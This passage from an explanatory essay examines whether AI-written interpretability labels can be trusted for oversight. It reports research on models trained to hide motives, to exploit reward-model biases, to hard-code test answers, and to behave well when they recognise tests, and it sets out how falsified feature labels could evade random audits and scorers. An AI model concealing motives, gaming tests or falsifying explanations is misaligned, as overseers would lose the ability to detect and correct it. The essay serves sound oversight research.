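- **Random features.** In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), stronger steering produced steadily larger effects in 51.8% of cases for the selected features, but also in 46.6% for randomly chosen active ones.
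- **Different strengths.** Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, suppressed a Gemma feature labelled as disclaimers about being an AI. At one strength, disclaimers fell from 97% to 61% of answers, and every answer adopted a collective "we", up from 6%. The label covered only the first effect.

If a feature passes the test at natural values and random features have a much smaller effect, that is good evidence that the model uses the feature as the label implies. A failure is harder to interpret. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports a preliminary check in which ablating one feature rarely changed behaviour that the researchers knew it was tied to, possibly because other features carried the same information. The test also takes a lot of computation, since Che and Li needed hundreds of answers for each setting and a language model to grade them.

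### How many labels to check

Human checks cost too much to run on every label, so an overseer might audit a random sample. If a share p of labels is false and the check never misses one, the probability of finding at least one false label among n is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.1% of a million labels are false, a random sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one false label. If only 10 of the million are false, the chance is about 1% (1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰). Raising the chance to 95% takes about 3,000 checks in the first case and 300,000 in the second. At $0.72 per check, the first would cost roughly $2,200 and the second $216,000.

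Real checks miss some false labels. If a check detects only half of them, the 63% chance of catching at least one falls to 39%. Finding no false labels among 1,000 is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 3,000 in the million. If every label is checked and the check wrongly flags 1% of the true ones, ten false labels would be mixed in with about 10,000 false alarms.

Random audits therefore work well for common errors, which turn up in modest samples, but poorly for rare concealment, especially if an explainer conceals only the features an overseer would care about. Finding rare concealment requires checks aimed at the features that matter. Suppose the overseer picks out 2,000 such features, and seven of the ten false labels are among them. Checking a random 1,000 of the 2,000 gives about a 99% chance (1 − 0.5⁷) of finding at least one false label. The same number of checks gave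 a 1% chance before.

It is safer to choose features that are active on texts of concern, such as known examples of fraud, or that affect the behaviour in question, because a search of the labels would miss falsely labelled features. This selection could still miss all ten false labels, which is a reason to keep some random checks.

### One label through every check

Suppose an overseer runs known phishing emails through a model and lists the features active on them. One feature is labelled "reminders about dental appointments" and has a balanced accuracy of 0.86, which falls to 0.51 with a shuffled label. The figures are invented, and those in the last column are averages for trusted labels.

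| Check | This label | Trusted labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original score | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Score after rewriting | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Score from an unrelated scorer | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| People predicting from the label | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Texts written to fit the label that activate the feature | 1 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Texts resembling active examples that activate the feature | 17 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
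| Intruders that people find | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Rewriting this label lowers its score by 0.25, compared with 0.03 for trusted labels, so the original wording was probably helping the scorer. The unrelated scorer gets little from the label, and people using it do barely better than guessing. The same explainer correctly labelled 46 of 50 features with known meanings, so it isn't generally bad at labelling.

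The feature itself looks sound, since people can find the intruder and new texts resembling its examples usually activate it. But reminders about dental appointments almost never activate it. The overseer then sets the feature to a high natural value while the model writes 400 customer emails. Requests for passwords rise from 1% to 9% of emails, compared with 2% when the overseer raises a random feature instead. Mentions of appointments stay at 4%.

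The overseer replaces the label with "emails that trick people into revealing passwords", and people's accuracy rises from 0.54 to 0.83. The overseer still doesn't know why the first label scored well, but the explainer and scorer may share a phrasing habit. The overseer next checks the explainer's labels for the other features that were active on the phishing emails.

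## Relying on model-written explanations to oversee more capable systems

Few labels will ever get as much scrutiny as the one about dental appointments. An overseer of a large model has to take most labels on trust, and the argument for caution about this has five premises:

1. People can't read every feature of a large model.
2. Overseers therefore act on labels that models have written.
3. They trust those labels because of their scores.
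4. A score supports that trust only if the scorer isn't cooperating with the explainer.
5. As systems improve, the best available explainer may be the system under oversight, a copy of it or a close relative.

If all five are true, people who oversee the most capable systems will depend on text that those systems could falsify, and the scores might not reveal the falsification. The argument depends only on the possibility of concealment, not on any current model concealing anything. The April 2025 finding established that possibility for models instructed to cooperate.

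In a natural language autoencoder, a copy of the overseen model already writes the explanations. In the study by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, other Claude models did much of the other work. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether claims were true, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out test audits, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded them. People checked samples of this work. For example, two of the researchers graded 22 audit reports by hand to calibrate the grader.

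Models are also taking on other kinds of safety research. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that Anthropic developed for its assessment of Claude 4. It holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced A3, an agent that mitigates safety failures in language models with minimal human intervention. These examples don't establish what share of safety research models now do.

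### Auditors who need only a few features

An auditor worried about fraud doesn't need 34 million labels, and may not need any. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had become "a big convert to probes". A probe is a small classifier that developers train on a model's activations to detect one property, using examples they have already sorted. Probes don't use an explainer, so there is no label to falsify. They also take very little compute to run. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda suggests using them as a first filter that triggers more resource-intensive tests.

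This works well for dangers that an auditor can name in advance and illustrate with examples, but it doesn't help with problems nobody has thought of. Finding those problems is a large part of the reason for labelling features.

One commenter on Nanda's post argues that overseers could manage with even less. They would only need to know whether deception is high and rising across model generations, or low and falling, and they could learn this with far from a complete list of features. But the measure of deception would have to work equally well on every generation. If later models were better at concealment, the measured level could fall while the true level rose.

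### Labels as leads to confirm

Overseers can use a label without trusting it by treating it as a hypothesis and looking for evidence that doesn't depend on the model that wrote it. Anthropic did this with the output of a natural language autoencoder during its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

Early versions of the model sometimes replied in a foreign language to prompts written entirely in English. In one case, where the model replied in Russian, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbalizer on activations from the conversation. It repeatedly described the user as someone whose first language was really Russian. These descriptions began before the prompt mentioned vodka, the first plausible cue. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

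The researchers then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each one, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply began and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. This made it unlikely that the verbalizer was simply prone to mentioning foreign languages.

The model seemed fixated on the user's "real" language, so the researchers suspected a fault in its training data. If someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the replies untranslated, the model could have learned to look for subtle signs of a foreign speaker. The researchers later found training data like this.

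Once the researchers had the data, the accuracy of the descriptions hardly mattered. The verbalizer often invents details, and it could even have been using a private code, but neither would have put faulty examples into the training data. Finding these examples doesn't prove that they caused every foreign-language reply. Proving that would require comparing the model with one trained without them. A single success also doesn't show how many equally plausible leads failed.

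The case is less reassuring about hidden problems. A Russian reply to an English question is obvious, so the auditors knew something was wrong and which conversations to examine. If a model's outputs look normal and its labels are misleading, auditors may have no reason to investigate.

### Weaker models as explainers and scorers

Developers can also avoid depending on the system under oversight by using a weaker model that they have better reason to trust. It might be too limited to carry out a deception, or people might have studied it for longer. Sparse autoencoder features suit this arrangement because the explainer works from ordinary text excerpts, which any language model can read. Scoring may be only modestly worse, judging by the smaller scorer that Paulo and colleagues tried.

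A weaker explainer could be a bigger problem. Suppose a feature tracks a subtle flaw in encryption software. A weak model might miss the flaw and label the feature "computer code", which is true but would not help anyone searching for security flaws. Using a weaker explainer reduces the risk of concealment but leads to more ordinary errors, which are likely to be most common for features that only a very capable model understands.

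Alternatively, the strong model could write the labels and an unrelated, weaker model could score them, with people examining the labels that the weaker model can't use. This should catch many signals that only closely related models can interpret, but people would also have to examine many accurate labels that are too difficult for the weaker model.

Nanda told 80,000 Hours about a more gradual approach. If developers get the early stages right, they can be fairly confident that one system isn't sabotaging them, which might let them be even more confident about the next generation. He added that it might not. Each step requires the trusted model to understand the next, more capable one, so a large jump in capability could make the approach fail.

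Using a weaker model to write the explanations is harder with natural language autoencoders, because the verbalizer has to interpret the target model's own activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer may report honestly even if the target would not, since training rewards it for conveying as much of the activation as possible. This reward gives some protection against omissions, because leaving information out should make the reconstruction worse. It is less effective against false claims, because a reconstructor can learn to extract information from them, as it did in Dingeto's toy models.

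### Ordinary errors and deliberate ones

Concealment may seem a minor concern if ordinary mistakes already spoil a large share of labels. In *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne report that 38% of labels from EleutherAI's Delphi software fail. They count a label as a failure for reasons that include factual errors, poor readability and mistaking a feature that affects the model's output for one that responds to its input. Even if a model falsified one label in 1,000, ordinary failures would be hundreds of times more common.

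They also asked experienced interpretability researchers to write labels with the help of Neuronpedia. The researchers' labels scored 58%, compared with 84% for Delphi and 82% for an agent that could run experiments on features. The experts may have written worse labels, or the scoring may favour the way language models phrase things. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the result weak evidence of a ceiling on what such scores can measure.

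In everyday research, ordinary error probably does more harm than deceit, and better explainers would help more than checks for collusion. Oversight is different because a dangerous tendency may involve several features, and an overseer needs to find only one. If each label independently has a 38% chance of failing, the chance that three relevant labels all fail is 0.38³, or about 5%. For ten labels, it is less than 0.01%.

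A model that wanted to hide the tendency would falsify all ten labels, so having more relevant features would not help the overseer. Ordinary errors aren't fully independent either, since an explainer that misses one subtle feature may miss similar ones for the same reason. But unlike those errors, deliberate concealment depends on what the overseer is looking for, and it can do serious harm while affecting too few labels to noticeably change the overall error rate.

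### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

Anthropic has tested whether explanations help an auditor uncover something that a model is hiding. Researchers first trained the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, on invented documents about a supposed Oxford paper that listed 52 biases of reward models, which score answers during training. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the 52 biases and to conceal this.

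The auditor had to find the root cause of the target's odd habits, which was that the target had learned that they exploited errors in reward models. When Anthropic first ran the exercise with four teams of people, the three that succeeded all had access to the target and its training data. In the 2026 version, the auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the target and, depending on the experiment, use a natural language autoencoder, use a sparse autoencoder or search the training data. Researchers trained both autoencoders on general text that didn't include the invented documents.

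Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed that the model had added chocolate, and found descriptions that linked this habit to known biases of reward models.

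Sparse autoencoders did not reliably improve the win rate in any version of the test. They provided features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents, so the failure in 2026 was probably due more to which features the autoencoder had learned than to the quality of its labels. An overseer faces much the same problem in either case, because an idea without a feature has no label.

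The natural language autoencoder did not help in every setting. When auditors could search only the data from the first stage of training, they quickly found the invented documents it contained, and the autoencoder's descriptions were almost a distraction. The researchers had also changed an earlier grading rubric to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. The change was reasonable because the old rubric undervalued such evidence, but it may have favoured the new tool. Anthropic calls the exercise a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

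The result still bears on the worry about using a copy of the overseen system, because the verbalizer started as a copy of a model that had learned to conceal its motive, yet its descriptions revealed that motive. A model that conceals something in conversation won't necessarily conceal it when describing activations, although nothing in the verbalizer's training rewarded concealment.

*AuditBench* covers a wider range of targets. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

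With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by having another language model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of target, though they helped in particular cases. For one kind of model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs by conversation alone and in eight with sparse autoencoder features, which pointed it towards questions about AI policy.

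Accurate labels did not always lead the agent to test for the right behaviour. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to tests. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but after seeing it, the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not test for cheating.

Tools that read or alter activations also became less useful as the targets became harder to audit. On models trained with invented documents and the milder training against confession, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stricter training, they lowered it by 3.5 percentage points on models trained with invented documents and by 3.8 on models trained on example conversations. These results show that an overseer can't assume a tool that helps with one kind of model will help with another. Sheshadri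 and colleagues warn that a benchmark with only one kind of target could create false confidence. The results aren't evidence that the models had learned to hide their internal workings, because the training punished confessions in words and did not target the activations.

### Raising an alarm and giving clearance

An overseer can use explanations to raise an alarm when one points to a problem, or to clear a system when none does. The Russian replies were an example of the first use. Nanda is more optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment than to rule it out, and writes that failing to find misalignment "tells us little".

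Falsified explanations make both uses less reliable, but they harm clearance more. Suppose an overseer starts with a 10% probability that a system has a dangerous tendency. If the system has the tendency, honest explanations produce a warning 80% of the time and falsified ones 10% of the time. If it doesn't, either kind produces a false warning 5% of the time. These figures are invented, and the last two rows are calculated from them using Bayes' rule.

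| | Honest explanations | Falsified explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a warning if the tendency exists | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of a warning if it doesn't | 5% | 5% |
| Probability of the tendency after a warning | 64% | 18% |
| Probability of the tendency after no warning | 2.3% | 9.5% |

If the explanations are honest, the absence of a warning reduces the probability that the system is dangerous from 10% to 2.3%, which might be enough to justify releasing it. If they are falsified, the probability falls only to 9.5%, so an overseer who wrongly assumes they are honest will underestimate the danger by a factor of about four.

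After a warning, the same overseer would overestimate the danger, believing it to be 64% when it is 18%. That mistake is easier to correct, because a warning gives the overseer something specific to investigate. The overseer can search the training data, test the model's behaviour or change the feature. Without a warning, the overseer has nothing in particular to follow up, and the mistaken belief that the system is safe makes further investigation less likely.

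Explanations can miss a problem even when no model is concealing it. In an Anthropic test that gives Claude Opus 4.6 an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. Descriptions of 50 randomly chosen tokens from each response revealed this suspicion less often than the response text did. Even descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention it. Anyone relying on the descriptions alone would have underestimated how often the model suspected a test.

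The choice of layer can have the same effect. In the audit of the model with the hidden motive, the successful autoencoder read a layer just before the middle of the model. Explanations from autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but never the idea of reward-model bias. Anthropic used that depth for its main evaluations, so an auditor who did the same could have missed the motive. Coverage is also limited because describing every token becomes too expensive to be practical in conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens.

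An otherwise careful investigation can also rely on inferences from missing evidence. In another case from the Opus 4.6 audit, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive. A separate method confirmed that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. This supports their account of where the answer came from, but their conclusion that the model had no plan rests partly on the absence of earlier references to deception.

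Behavioural tests can also make an unsafe model look safe. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda's team at DeepMind, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour in 0% of Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Interpretability exposed the problem. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

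The success rates from the hidden-motive audit show that a single clean result can be weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive. Even if an auditor detects a hidden motive 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the probability of a hidden motive only from 10% to 8.6%. Repeating the audit helps if each run has an independent chance of success. With a 12% success rate, 20 runs would have a 92% chance of producing at least one correct report, although someone would have to recognise the two or three correct reports expected among the 20. More runs don't help if the explanations leave out the motive every time.

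A developer could better justify clearing a model by measuring how often its audit catches models known to be dangerous. Anthropic designed a blind test like this for its pre-release audit, using three models trained to sabotage work and two harmless ones. The sabotage models were not trained to hide what they did, and Anthropic describes the test as covering basic cases. A good result would therefore be weak evidence that the audit could catch a model that conceals its behaviour, and weaker still for one that also falsifies explanations of its features. Testing the audit on that last case would require models trained to do both.

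Nanda doubts that any current approach, whether it studies a model's internals or its behaviour, can provide high reliability for systems far more capable than people. He suggests that high reliability might mean roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. One reason for his doubt is that it is hard to prove a model contains no mechanism for deception, since researchers may have missed it. He still recommends interpretability as one safeguard among several, because a method that misses much can be useful if it catches some of what the others miss. In a 2025 essay, his team similarly describes near-complete reverse-engineering of models as far out of reach, but points to practical successes from partial understanding.

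Nanda is less sure how far the field could progress if large numbers of AI systems were doing the research. He says they could inspect every sparse autoencoder feature in detail. That would make up for the shortage of human readers, but it would make overseers even more dependent on what models write.

In the discussion of Nanda's post, one commenter proposed a way to get a safe system without proving that nothing is hidden. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with anything that might be hidden in it. Another commenter replied that existing explanations account for no more than 20–50% of even the small parts of models they address. In a further reply, a commenter warned that a model rebuilt from sparse autoencoder features could keep unwanted behaviour, partly because features may not mean quite what people think. If a feature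 involved in deception were labelled "legal prose", researchers would think they understood it and leave it in.
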